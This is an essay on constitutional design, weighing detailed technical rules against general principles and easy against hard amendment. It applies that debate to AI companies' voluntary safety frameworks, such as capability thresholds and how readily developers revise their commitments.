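# Detailed technical rules versus general principles in entrenched texts, and what AI safety commitments can fix in advance

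## Entrenched texts, amendment rules and AI safety frameworks

Constitutions and other founding texts are usually harder to change than the ordinary rules made under them, so their drafters must decide how much to include. They can state a few general principles and leave the rest to later legislators and judges, or they can settle particular matters in advance, down to sums of money and the membership of committees. Constitution-makers have disagreed about this choice since the eighteenth century. Many AI companies publish policies for limiting the most severe risks from their models, and they now face a similar choice about how precisely to state what they will do and when.

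### Entrenchment and the ways of amending a constitution

Entrenchment means making a provision harder to change than ordinary rules. In most countries a simple majority of legislators can pass or repeal an ordinary law. Changing an entrenched provision requires more, such as a supermajority in the legislature, a referendum, the consent of member states or provinces, or, as in Sweden, two parliamentary votes with a general election between them. A text's rigidity is how hard its formal amendment rule makes it to change, and this varies by degree. At the far end, Germany's Basic Law bars any amendment to a few principles, including the protection of human dignity.

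The US Constitution is one of the harder constitutions to amend. Under Article V, either two-thirds of each house of Congress must propose an amendment, or a convention called at the request of two-thirds of the state legislatures must do so. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. The states have ratified 27 amendments, the first ten together in 1791 and the other seventeen one at a time since.

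Each American state also has a constitution, and these are easier to amend. Typically the legislature proposes an amendment and the voters approve it in a referendum; only Delaware requires no popular vote. In some states, citizens can put an amendment on the ballot by petition. In Florida, two commissions that convene every 20 years can send amendments directly to the voters, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. States can also replace their constitutions entirely. *American Constitutional Exceptionalism Revisited* (Versteeg and Zackin, 2014) reports that Americans have written 149 state constitutions and approved thousands of amendments to them.

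### Length, scope and detail

The U.S. Constitution, with all its amendments, has 7,762 words, about a third of the average for national constitutions, which Versteeg and Zackin put at 21,960. India's is the longest national constitution, at 146,385 words. U.S. state constitutions average 36,333 words, or 30,133 without Alabama's.

State constitutions vary widely in length. *State Constitutions* (2018), a reference table in The Book of the States, lists Vermont's as the shortest, at 8,565 words, and Alabama's as the longest, at 388,882. Counts differ slightly between sources and go out of date as voters approve amendments. Alabama adopted a new constitution in 2022, which the table *Number and length of state constitutions* (2024) lists at 373,000 words. The state's 1901 constitution had 30,747 words when it was adopted and grew more than tenfold by amendment. The amendment that set up a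 land conservation trust is longer than the federal Constitution, and many other amendments apply to only one county.

Length by itself is a crude measure because a text can be long for two reasons, which Ginsburg (2010) distinguishes in *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement*. One is scope, the range of subjects a constitution covers. The other is detail, how far it regulates each subject rather than leaving it to ordinary law.

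Provisions on courts show how much constitutions differ in detail. The US Constitution's provisions establishing the federal judiciary, including its jurisdiction, the appointment and pay of judges, and trial by jury, take up 291 words. Alabama's take almost 3,000, and Ecuador's almost 4,000. The drafters in Alabama and Ecuador wrote more about the same tasks; as Versteeg and Zackin point out, judges there do not perform a wider range of tasks than American federal judges.

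Constitutions also differ in scope, or which subjects they cover. Alabama's has provisions on catfish and swine and Delaware's has one on bingo, while the U.S. Constitution covers none of these. The subjects thought to belong in a constitution also change over time. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted a quarter of its space to the telegraph and the railways. Ginsburg remarks that drafters in this century would hardly consider these subjects.

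A constitution can cover many subjects without treating each in detail. Thailand's 1997 constitution covered many institutions in great detail, including a separate selection committee for each independent watchdog agency. Japan's 1946 constitution also covers a wide range of subjects, but briefly. A broad text can therefore leave most decisions open, and readers have to look at the kind of provisions its drafters wrote to know how much they fixed in advance.

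### Rules and standards

The standard legal distinction between rules and standards, which the legal economist Louis Kaplow sets out in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), depends on when a law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or other official settles the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what someone has done. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The US Constitution has both. It sets a minimum age of 35 for presidents, which officials can apply by checking a candidate's date of birth, and it forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", a phrase judges are still interpreting.

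Rules typically take more effort to create than standards, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer before cases arise. Standards tend to take more effort to use, because a person who wants to comply has to predict what an official will later decide, and the official has to work out the answer for each case. A rule is therefore worth writing where the same situation comes up again and again, since lawmakers only have to write it once, but not where the situation may never arise. Kaplow argues that where people can easily find out what a rule means for something they plan to do, they are also more likely to act in line with it than with a standard that will get its content only later.

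Critics often complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. Kaplow replies by separating when a command's content is set from how complex it is. A speed rule can be a single limit or a long schedule of limits for different roads, vehicles and weather. The schedule fits the cases better but takes more work to write and read.

Entrenching a detailed rule makes it harder to correct when circumstances change. A legislature can update an outdated number in a statute with an ordinary vote, but changing one in a rigid constitution takes a supermajority or a referendum. Until reformers win one, officials must either apply a bad rule or find a way around it. A standard avoids some of this problem because the people applying it can take account of new circumstances without amending the text. But this flexibility also makes it a weaker constraint, since those people may be the ones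 the drafters wanted to constrain.

### What an AI safety framework contains

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the purpose of these frameworks as keeping the risks of developing and deploying the models at an acceptable level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more did so later. METR has counted twelve companies that published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

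The frameworks have much in common. A developer commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities, typically during training, before release and after release. It describes how it will protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and which safeguards it will place on how the models are used. It also states who, inside or outside the company, will check that it does these things.

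AI safety frameworks usually centre on a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that is meant to trigger stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. This finding meant OpenAI had to apply stronger safeguards.

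An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a given threshold, specified safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once made a very broad one. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

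### Three kinds of commitment on biological weapons

The provisions of a single framework can differ as much as a minimum age differs from a ban on cruel punishment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, for example, contains three kinds of commitment around its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

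A technical rule is a provision whose content is settled in advance, such as a number, a named test or a listed safeguard. Anthropic promises a list of protections for models past the threshold. These include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous material, which must be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers it deployed. The list also includes access controls for trusted users exempt from that screening, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the screening. An outsider with enough access could check these items one by one.

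A general duty states an aim or standard and leaves its application to later judgment. For example, under the same part of the policy, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights. Nobody has settled in advance what makes an argument strong. The duty is also weaker than it may look, because Anthropic offers it as a recommendation for the whole industry and expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will.

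A procedural commitment is a promise about how decisions are made, reviewed, published or changed, whatever the outcome. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining from each threat, including biological weapons, after its safeguards are applied. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly. About once a year, a third party must check whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic could do all of this faithfully and still conclude that a dangerous model is safe enough to release.

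Real provisions can mix technical rules with general principles. The list of safeguards is a technical rule, but Anthropic allows the specifics to change so long as the protection is equal or better, and someone will have to judge what counts as equal. The threshold has no number and uses words such as "significantly" and "serious", so deciding whether a model has crossed it also depends partly on judgment. Anthropic says it prefers arguments to fixed tests because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. This is much like the trade-off Kaplow described, because the company avoids the work of settling the content early and leaves it to whoever later has to apply or check the commitment.

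### Voluntary frameworks and the problem of entrenching them

None of these commitments is entrenched, because the company that wrote a voluntary framework can revise it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This lets outsiders see changes but gives them no power to stop or delay them.

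Companies do use this freedom. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and has issued nine versions since September 2023. In the February 2026 rewrite, it dropped its promise to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold. The report appeared in August, two weeks before OpenAI announced that the model had met the threshold.

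A legislature could make such commitments harder to change by writing them into law, and a company could do so by putting them in its charter and requiring an outside body's consent to alter them. Whether this would be wise depends partly on what the commitments contain. Ginsburg distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that constitution-makers face. Those who fear that rivals will hold power later want a detailed, entrenched text that limits what those rivals can do, while those who expect the world to change, for example through new technology, want looser terms that they can adjust. He thinks the first motive probably prevails when both are present.

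Both considerations apply strongly to AI. The public has reason to worry that a company under commercial pressure will relax its promises just when they begin to hurt its business, which supports setting exact thresholds that the company cannot alter alone. But the models and the methods for testing them change within months, and an exact threshold may be badly out of date by the time a model reaches it. The question is whether commitments tied to particular capability thresholds and evaluation methods can be entrenched at all, or whether only general duties and procedures can last while the technology changes this quickly.

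AI safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, too short a time for their own record to show what they can fix in advance. Constitutions provide more than two centuries of evidence, and they vary widely in how detailed they are and how hard they are to amend. Their drafters faced the same basic problem of binding people they did not fully trust, in circumstances they could not foresee. The comparison is limited, because a company has no voters to ratify its amendments, and no constitutional court enforces a purely voluntary policy.

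## The case for short texts that state general principles

People who want an entrenched text to be short usually want it to last. Later generations have less reason to replace a constitution that settles only what they are likely to keep accepting. Thomas Jefferson, however, doubted that a constitution should outlast the generation that wrote it.

### Whether one generation can bind the next

In September 1789, six months after the US Constitution took effect, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison, one of its drafters, that one generation may not bind another because the earth belongs to the living (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*). He started with public debt and used a French mortality table to work out how long an obligation could hold. Half of all people aged 21 or over at a given moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most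 of those who had agreed to the obligation would be gone. He applied the same reasoning to constitutions and concluded that each one expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson anticipated the objection that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He thought the power to repeal was a poor substitute for an expiry date. Repeal takes organised effort, and unequal representation, bribery, factions and procedural checks can all defeat it. A law may therefore survive long after most people have stopped wanting it.

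Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was great but would work badly in practice. A government that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect people give old institutions, and he thought even the most rational government might need some of that respect. Each renewal could create new factions, and if the people failed to act in time, the country might have no government. Letting ordinary laws expire would be worse, because most property rights depend on them and owners would face a struggle over their property every 19 years.

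Madison also disputed the principle. He argued that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that those who enjoy the improvements owe something for them. A debt taken on to repel an invasion, for example, benefits people not yet born. He thought that people who do not object to an established constitution tacitly consent to it. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would not bind anyone born after its adoption, because they had never voted for it.

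Madison's letter is about how long a constitution should last, not how long its text should be. Elsewhere, Ginsburg credits him with preferring short constitutions that supply only a framework. The two views are compatible, because frequent amendment would reduce some of the same respect for a constitution that frequent replacement would.

### "The prolixity of a legal code"

Edmund Randolph, a Virginian at the convention that wrote the US Constitution, had already connected brevity with durability. In *Draft Sketch of Constitution by Edmund Randolph* (July 1787), he advised his fellow drafters to insert "essential principles only", so that they would not clog the work of government by making permanent those provisions "which ought to be accommodated to times and events".

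Randolph found the advice hard to follow. The same sketch included a formula for senators' pay. Every six years, a special jury of merchants and farmers would declare the average value of wheat over the previous six, and senators would receive the value of a fixed number of bushels for each day's work. The formula was a clever attempt to keep the value of their pay stable, but he or a colleague crossed it out, and the finished Constitution leaves the pay of Congress to ordinary law.

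The best-known statement of this view is Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). The Constitution does not list setting up a national bank among the powers of Congress, but Marshall upheld the bank, partly because he thought nobody should expect a constitution to list such things. He wrote that a text that spelled out every power and every means of using it "would partake of the prolixity of a legal code", that people could hardly hold it in their minds, and that the public would probably never understand it. He concluded that a constitution should mark only the great outlines.

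Marshall gave an example of the trouble one precise word could cause. The Articles of Confederation, the earlier agreement among the states, kept for the states every power not "expressly" given to the Union. The Tenth Amendment also reserves powers to the states, but its drafters left that word out. Marshall thought they probably did so because they remembered the embarrassments it had caused.

### The game between founders and later generations

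George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has developed this old advice into a theory. In *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* (2025), he describes constitution-making as a game between the founders who write a text and the generations who live under it.

The founders move first and make three decisions about each subject. With public pensions, for example, they decide whether to mention them and, if so, how much to say and how hard the provisions will be to change. They could write one sentence on support in old age or a full schedule of retirement ages and contribution rates. A later generation then chooses whether to try to revise the text. It will want to do so more often if the founders covered many subjects in detail, since more provisions can then conflict with its aims, and it will succeed more often if the provisions are easy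 to change.

Tsebelis looks for combinations of choices that form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is the best one available when it is made, given what the others will do next. He concludes that one combination fails this test: founders write a detailed provision and lock it weakly, and a later generation is willing to change it.

He presents only a game form, which gives the order of moves without payoffs, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct by working backwards. If the founders leave pensions out, legislators can deal with them by ordinary law. If they entrench a principle that nearly everyone accepts, later generations have little reason to attack it. A detailed pension schedule may annoy later generations, who will usually have to live with it if it is strongly entrenched but will replace it if it is not. Founders who wanted the schedule to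 last and foresaw this would have entrenched it strongly or left it out.

The conclusion therefore depends on what founders want. Tsebelis assumes that they want stable rules, because people need to know their rights and the rules of political competition in advance. Founders who only wanted to instruct the current legislature would lose nothing if the constitution were easy to amend, and Versteeg and Zackin defend detailed, flexible constitutions for roughly this reason.

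The theory borrows from economics. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that economic policy should follow rules, because a government free to choose afresh each time will drift from its own earlier plans. Many countries have therefore handed monetary policy to an independent central bank, so that governments cannot adjust it to suit the next election. Tsebelis points out that constitution-makers cannot do the same, because a democracy has no authority above the people that could be given control of the constitution.

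### Time inconsistency

Even strict amendment rules may not protect a detailed text, because a later generation may assemble the required supermajority if a provision causes enough trouble. Tsebelis measures this as "time inconsistency", the actual amendment rate minus the rate that the constitution's rigidity predicts.

He gets the prediction by comparing democracies and fitting a straight line, along which amendments become rarer as rigidity rises. If *r* is a constitution's rigidity and *k* and *a* are positive constants, the predicted rate is *k* − *a* × *r*. Writing *f* for the actual rate, time inconsistency *t* is:

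*t* = *f* − (*k* − *a* × *r*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rigidity runs from 0 to 5 and that the line predicts 10 − 2 × *r* amendments per decade. If a constitution with a rigidity of 4 has 9 amendments per decade, the line predicts 2, so its time inconsistency is 9 − 2 = 7. If another constitution also has 9 but its rigidity is 1, the line predicts 8, so its time inconsistency is 1. Both texts change equally often, but only people in the first country keep overcoming obstacles that the founders meant to be serious. A constitution with a rigidity of 4 and one amendment per decade would score −1, meaning that it changes less often than its rigidity predicts.

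Mexico and Brazil score high on time inconsistency, meaning that their constitutions are hard to amend but are amended often. Brazil requires three-fifths of both chambers to approve a change twice, and Mexico requires large majorities in both chambers and the consent of most states. Yet Tsebelis (2017), in *The Time Inconsistency of Long Constitutions*, counted close to a hundred amendments in each country since 1990. He blames provisions that the founders locked in and that the people who now control the amendment process consider inappropriate. In regressions across democracies, he finds that longer constitutions are associated with more time inconsistency, and Adam Brown finds that longer constitutions in US states are associated with weaker economies.

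The usefulness of the time inconsistency measure depends on how well rigidity predicts how often countries amend their constitutions. Tsebelis acknowledges that researchers' indicators of rigidity agree poorly with one another and are only weakly related to amendment rates. If rigidity predicted nothing, *a* would be zero, and time inconsistency would be the amendment rate minus a constant, which would add nothing to a simple count of amendments.

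### What founders should lock

Tsebelis also thinks that founders who lock in too much are arrogant, and quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in support. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argued that anyone who entrenches a formula shows confidence in their own wording and distrust of everyone who might want to change it. They must think any alternative elected legislators propose, next year or in ten years, is likely to be "wrong-headed or ill motivated".

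A founder who puts a rule beyond legislators' reach has to assume that those who would later choose a different one are probably foolish or corrupt. The more detailed the rule is, the harder that is to believe. For example, legislators who all want fair trials may reasonably disagree about how many jurors should sit.

But defenders of short constitutions cannot easily rely on Waldron. He made the charge against entrenched bills of rights, many of which are brief and general, and he opposes letting courts overrule legislatures on questions of rights. Anyone who accepts his whole argument has a reason to leave rights out of even a short entrenched text.

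Tsebelis draws a narrower conclusion, that founders should lock in only rules that people widely accept and are unlikely to overturn. For constitutions that are already too long, he recommends deleting provisions that get in the way rather than rewriting them. He also allows that loosening the amendment rule is a good remedy when frequent amendments result from unforeseeable events.

Tsebelis disagrees with the idea that constitutions amended often should be made harder to amend. He thinks that because amending a constitution is so difficult, people who manage it must have needed the change. The political theorist Stephen Holmes compared a constitution to Peter sober and the electorate to Peter drunk, which suggests instead that frequent amendments call for stricter amendment rules.

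This conclusion seems hasty. A successful amendment shows that a large coalition wanted to remove a restriction, but the founders may have written the restriction to stop such a coalition. He himself says that party coalitions in Mexico have made amending the constitution as easy as passing a law, so the number of amendments there is weak evidence of how badly anyone needed them.

His advice does allow some technical rules. Many constitutions contain details that hardly affect political behaviour, such as the description of the flag in Spain's, and he expects amendments to concentrate on provisions that restrict what governments can do. Ginsburg similarly argues that it may matter little whether legislators must be at least 24, 25 or 26, but a country needs some answer and, once it has one, rarely has much reason to reopen the question. AI capability thresholds are different because they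 determine which models need costly safeguards, so people will keep arguing about where to set them.

### Change through interpretation

A short constitution can go for decades without amendment while its meaning changes a great deal. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection allowed racial segregation. In 1954 it held that the same guarantee, with its wording unchanged, forbade segregation in public schools. The American Constitution Society (2009), a progressive legal organisation, holds that the framers wrote general outlines so that later generations could work out their meaning as they met new problems.

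Tsebelis explains why judges have the most freedom where amendment is hardest. If an amendment needs the consent of three bodies, each with its own ideal version of a provision, the three ideals can be plotted as the corners of a triangle, which he calls the constitutional core. When the present provision lies outside the triangle, all three bodies can gain by moving it to some point inside. Once it is inside, any move takes at least one body further from its ideal, and that body will veto it.

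A constitutional court can reinterpret a provision without the consent of the three bodies that must agree to amend it. If the old and new meanings both lie within the triangle formed by the bodies' preferred positions, they cannot agree on an amendment to reverse the change. This area, called the core, expands with larger required majorities, more bodies whose consent is needed, or greater political polarisation. Tsebelis thinks the exceptionally large American core allowed the Supreme Court to decide the major disputes over school segregation, abortion and same-sex marriage.

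Judicial reinterpretation is a serious problem for the case for short texts. In Tsebelis's account, short, firmly entrenched constitutions change least by amendment, but general wording and firm entrenchment also give judges the most room to change what the text means. His measure does not count these changes. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, another chapter of his 2025 book, treats amendment as something people attempt only when they cannot get what they want within the existing constitution, and it includes judicial interpretation among the ways they can get it. A country whose judges keep changing the meaning of a brief text will therefore look very stable on his measure.

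Madison believed that the national bank was constitutional, but in 1819 he objected that Marshall's reasoning made it impossible to set any practical limit to the powers of Congress.

Adding detail would only partly prevent this, because interpretation can depart from precise wording too. Ginsburg imagines a constitution that requires voting at the weekend. Over time people might come to read it as requiring a Sunday, or even a Tuesday, and the rule would still work as long as everyone read it the same way.

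Others think judges should develop the text. In *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), the philosopher Wil Waluchow answered Waldron by comparing a charter of rights to a living tree that grows as judges apply it, much as the common law has grown case by case. Founders who expect this growth need not believe they have found the right formula for all time. But the reply answers Waldron's complaint about distrust less well, because it gives judges a task he wanted elected legislators to perform.

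The case for short texts also assumes that judges are independent of the government whose powers they interpret. Voluntary AI safety frameworks have no such judges. If a framework contained only general duties, such as Anthropic's "strong argument" standard, the company could relax them by reading them more loosely, without having to publish an amendment.

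## The case for detailed texts that are easy to amend

Many constitutions are long, detailed and often amended. Versteeg and Zackin, a law professor and a political scientist, think this can be a sensible way for voters to control the people who govern them, though people who favour short texts tend to see it as a failure of restraint. In Versteeg and Zackin's account, voters write down what officials may and must do, and change the instructions when the results disappoint them. Such instructions soon go out of date, so voters need an easy way to amend them.

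### Voters and their agents

The argument begins with the principal-agent problem in economics. A person who hires someone to do a job (the principal) usually knows less about the work than the person doing it (the agent), so the agent can shirk, or serve somebody else, without the principal finding out. A car owner, for example, may be unable to tell whether an expensive repair was necessary. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs.

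In *Subconstitutionalism*, Ginsburg and Posner (2010) apply this to government, with the public as the principal and officials as its agents. They see many features of constitutions as ways to reduce agency costs. Elections let voters choose and dismiss their agents, and courts expose officials who exceed their powers. But voters still find it hard to enforce the rules, because each gains little from watching the government closely and they often disagree about whether an official has broken a rule.

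A precise rule leaves less room for that disagreement. Voters could argue about whether a legislature has borrowed "imprudently", but they can check whether it has borrowed more than a fixed sum.

In the American federal model, judges enforce a few general limits that are very hard to change. Versteeg and Zackin point out that judges are also agents, and voters can do little when judges misuse the freedom they get from a brief text that is hard to amend. Drafters who distrust every branch of government may prefer to give all of them specific orders. Versteeg and Zackin see limiting government as the purpose of a constitution, and entrenchment as only one way to do it.

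American states have a further reason to write detailed constitutions. The federal government has only the powers that the US Constitution grants it, so the drafters could limit Congress by leaving a subject out. State governments don't need such a grant, so if a state's constitution doesn't mention borrowing, its legislature can borrow as much as lenders will allow. A state constitution that marked only the great outlines, as Marshall recommended, would leave legislators free to do almost anything it did not forbid.

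### Canals, banks and special charters

In the decades before 1840, many states borrowed heavily to build canals and set up banks. Wallis (2005), in *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption*, calls some of these schemes "taxless finance". Legislators could promise a canal without raising taxes, and taxpayers would pay only if the project failed. Many projects failed, and in the early 1840s several states stopped paying interest on their debts.

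Voters responded by changing their constitutions. Wallis reports that eleven states adopted new ones between 1842 and 1852 that set procedures for issuing debt and chartering corporations. Nineteenth-century state conventions capped state debt at fairly low levels, restricted the gifts legislators could take from corporations, and barred states from financing canals and similar works. A legislature that later wanted to pay for a new kind of project had to seek a constitutional amendment first, so the ban could be changed, but not by legislators alone.

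The history of special charters shows why an ordinary law might not have been enough. Nineteenth-century legislatures regularly passed bills to benefit particular people, towns and businesses, including charters that created a single bank or company. Many states then passed general incorporation laws, under which anyone who met the conditions could form a company. The Panorama's *States, Not Nation* (2021) argues that these laws did little to curb the special favours. A legislature could pass a general law and still pass another act for a favoured company the following week. Constitutional revisions brought change, beginning in Indiana in 1851 and spreading to almost all the other states over the next few decades.

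Other groups used state constitutions to make governments do more. Midwestern farmers who feared powerful corporations won provisions authorising legislatures to regulate railway rates and to run grain elevators, where farmers stored their crops. They also won instructions to set up agricultural colleges. Minnesota voters created an environmental trust fund in 1988 and later required the state to put 40 per cent of its lottery proceeds into it. An instruction that names the source of the money is harder to ignore than a general duty to protect nature.

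### Amendments that overrule courts

Voters have also used detail to correct judges. In 1980 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the death penalty violated the state's constitution. Two years later voters approved an amendment under which no provision of the constitution "shall be construed as prohibiting the imposition of the punishment of death". The amendment left the earlier guarantees in place but ruled out one reading of them.

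New York's constitution has a similar provision, which prevents judges from reading anything in the constitution as a bar to laws that compensate injured employees. After judges in other states had begun to recognise gay rights, but before its own courts had ruled, Louisiana forbade its officials and courts to interpret its constitution as requiring same-sex marriage. The drafters of Canada's and India's constitutions tried to avoid the problem from the start. They chose narrower wording than "due process of law" because American judges had used that phrase to strike down economic regulation.

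Even precise amendments may not control judges completely. The amendment Massachusetts voters approved in 1982 closed off one constitutional argument against the death penalty, and the state then passed a new death penalty law. In *Commonwealth v. Colon-Cruz* (1984), the same court struck that law down under another part of the constitution. Only defendants who went to trial risked execution under the law, and the court held that this put improper pressure on defendants to plead guilty.

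Rosalind Dixon, a constitutional scholar who reviewed Versteeg and Zackin's work for Jotwell in 2016, warns that adding detail can even give judges more discretion. If drafters add many specific provisions, some will conflict, and courts will have to decide which prevails. Dixon also doubts that amendments aimed at courts have the same purpose as those aimed at legislatures. Some state provisions on working hours required legislators to limit them, while others barred courts from striking down any limits legislators chose to pass.

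This is a fair criticism of the claim that such constitutions express distrust of all officials. The Massachusetts amendment gave legislators back a choice that the court had taken away, but did not order them to restore the death penalty. The voters who supported it may therefore have trusted legislators more than judges.

### Why easy amendment makes detail easier to agree on

Writing detailed rules is difficult because people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it. Two parties may both want the state to borrow responsibly but want very different limits on its debt. They also cannot foresee every circumstance in which a limit will apply. Economists call an agreement an incomplete contract if it does not provide for every circumstance. Versteeg and Zackin think all constitutions are incomplete in this way.

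Drafters can write standards and leave judges to fill in the gaps, or they can write specific terms and renegotiate them when they stop working. The second approach is practical only if the terms are easy to change. Versteeg and Zackin argue that the prospect of renegotiation also helps the parties agree in the first place, because nobody has to live with a mistake for long.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party thinks a proposed debt limit has an even chance of being too low, and that such a mistake would cost the party's supporters $10 million a year. If correcting it would take 40 years, the expected loss is 0.5 × 40 × 10, or $200 million, and the party will fight hard over the number. If correcting it would take two years, the expected loss is $10 million, and the party may prefer to compromise. Versteeg and Zackin also cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, who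 showed that when a social contract is incomplete, letting a simple majority amend it is better than requiring everyone's consent.

Easy amendment makes a text less useful to a party that wants a promise it can rely on. While negotiating South Africa's 1994 transitional constitution, the African National Congress demanded social and economic rights in exchange for protecting the property of the ruling elites. Property owners who expected to lose power would have gained little from a protection that the next majority could easily repeal. Detailed texts that are easy to amend therefore seem better suited to policies that voters expect to adjust than to guarantees for people who expect to be outvoted. Versteeg and Zackin concede that such constitutions are less likely to protect minorities well.

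### Whether these are failed short constitutions

Versteeg and Zackin argue that many drafters of state constitutions never meant their work to be permanent. They are replying to critics, who often dismiss these constitutions as mere legislation and treat every amendment as proof that the drafters could not keep to essentials. A delegate to Louisiana's convention of 1845 said that later generations "will certainly know better how to govern themselves than we can". Jefferson held a similar view, and Versteeg and Zackin counted twelve state constitutions that reflect something like it by requiring the legislature to ask voters at fixed intervals whether to hold a new convention. Six of these set the interval at 20 years, close to the 19 that Jefferson proposed.

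Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, extended the argument beyond the United States. They identified the periods in which different regions moved away from highly entrenched constitutions and examined the politics of each. They found that in every case, drafters were trying to limit the discretion of those who would interpret and implement the constitution.

This is good evidence that many individual provisions had a serious purpose, but weaker evidence that anyone designed the documents as a whole. Versteeg and Zackin observe that when a constitution is easy to amend, one group's success encourages others to demand their own provisions, so the text becomes more detailed. Alabama's voters may have had a good reason for each of their many amendments without wanting a constitution of more than 300,000 words.

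Versteeg and Zackin think other scholars have overlooked the strategy of writing detailed, flexible constitutions. They do not claim that such constitutions are better than short, entrenched ones, and suggest that each design may suit different conditions.

### Ginsburg and Posner's explanation

Ginsburg and Posner had already offered a different explanation of state constitutions. They argued that states can safely have loose ones because the federal Constitution already constrains their governments. A state that joins a federation gives up some powers, such as the power to make war, so its government can do less harm. Federal officials and courts watch it, and residents and businesses can leave if it governs badly. Its population is also smaller than the nation's and may be more alike, so people can more easily organise against officials who abuse their positions.

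If a governor of California abolished elections, the federal government would probably intervene, but no higher government would intervene if a president did the same to the whole country. Ginsburg and Posner therefore expect states to put weaker limits on their governments than nations do, and to make those limits easier to change. They know of no federation in which a state or provincial constitution is harder to amend than the national one. They also point out that only three American states give judges life tenure, as the federal government does. But they call their evidence "spotty" and open to other interpretations.

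They regard California's constitution as an arena where interest groups compete for benefits, and think it does little to restrain the state's government. They think this hardly matters, because federal supervision restrains it instead.

Versteeg and Zackin reply that most countries also have detailed, frequently revised constitutions, even though no higher government supervises those countries. India has revised its constitution as often as Louisiana has. Belonging to a federation therefore cannot be the only reason that constitutions are detailed and often revised.

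The reply does not rule out some effect of federal supervision, however. State constitutions are longer than national ones on average, even without Alabama's, and states revise them more often. Dixon also gives an example of the federal Constitution protecting people from a detailed state provision. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the US Supreme Court used the Fourteenth Amendment's general and heavily entrenched guarantee of equal protection to override state amendments forbidding same-sex marriage, such as Louisiana's. Dixon suspects that detailed, flexible constitutions work only inside a more general framework of this kind.

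The debt limits of the 1840s are harder for Ginsburg and Posner to explain. The federal Constitution does not cap state borrowing, and the Supreme Court did not begin applying most of the Bill of Rights to the states until the twentieth century. Delegates who wanted to stop reckless borrowing had to write the limits themselves. Ginsburg and Posner could answer that their theory predicts stronger limits where federal supervision is weak, but they would then have to accept that some of the detail in state constitutions was a serious attempt to restrain government.

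### Who holds the power to amend

Detailed instructions cannot control officials who are free to rewrite them. Versteeg and Zackin acknowledge this risk and note that authoritarian leaders have sometimes amended constitutions to stay in office beyond their term limits. An easy amendment process makes this simpler.

Every American state except Delaware requires a popular vote on constitutional amendments, which makes such abuse harder, and seventeen states also let citizens propose amendments. State constitutions are therefore easy for voters to change but much harder for legislators to change alone, which helps explain why the constitutional bans on special charters worked better than ordinary laws.

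Many national constitutions lack this protection. India's parliament, for example, can amend most of the constitution without a referendum, so its frequent amendments may reflect what officials wanted more than what voters told them to do. This weakens Versteeg and Zackin's reply to Ginsburg and Posner, because two constitutions can be equally detailed and amended equally often while only one lets voters control the government.

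Another safeguard, besides a referendum, is an intervening election. Ginsburg and Posner note that many democracies require two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, which gives voters a chance to remove its supporters in between. With either safeguard, people other than the officials being restrained must be able to stop a change. Nobody outside the company has that power over a voluntary AI safety framework.

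## The case for fixing duties and procedures and keeping technical detail amendable

A text can make a few basic duties very hard to change and still provide a quicker way to update its numbers and lists. Some constitutions, an environmental treaty and the newest AI laws all do this in some form, but they differ a good deal in who can make the updates.

### Tiered constitutions

In *Tiered Constitutional Design* (2018), Rosalind Dixon and David Landau describe an alternative they call tiered design, in which most provisions of a constitution are fairly easy to amend but a few need a harder procedure.

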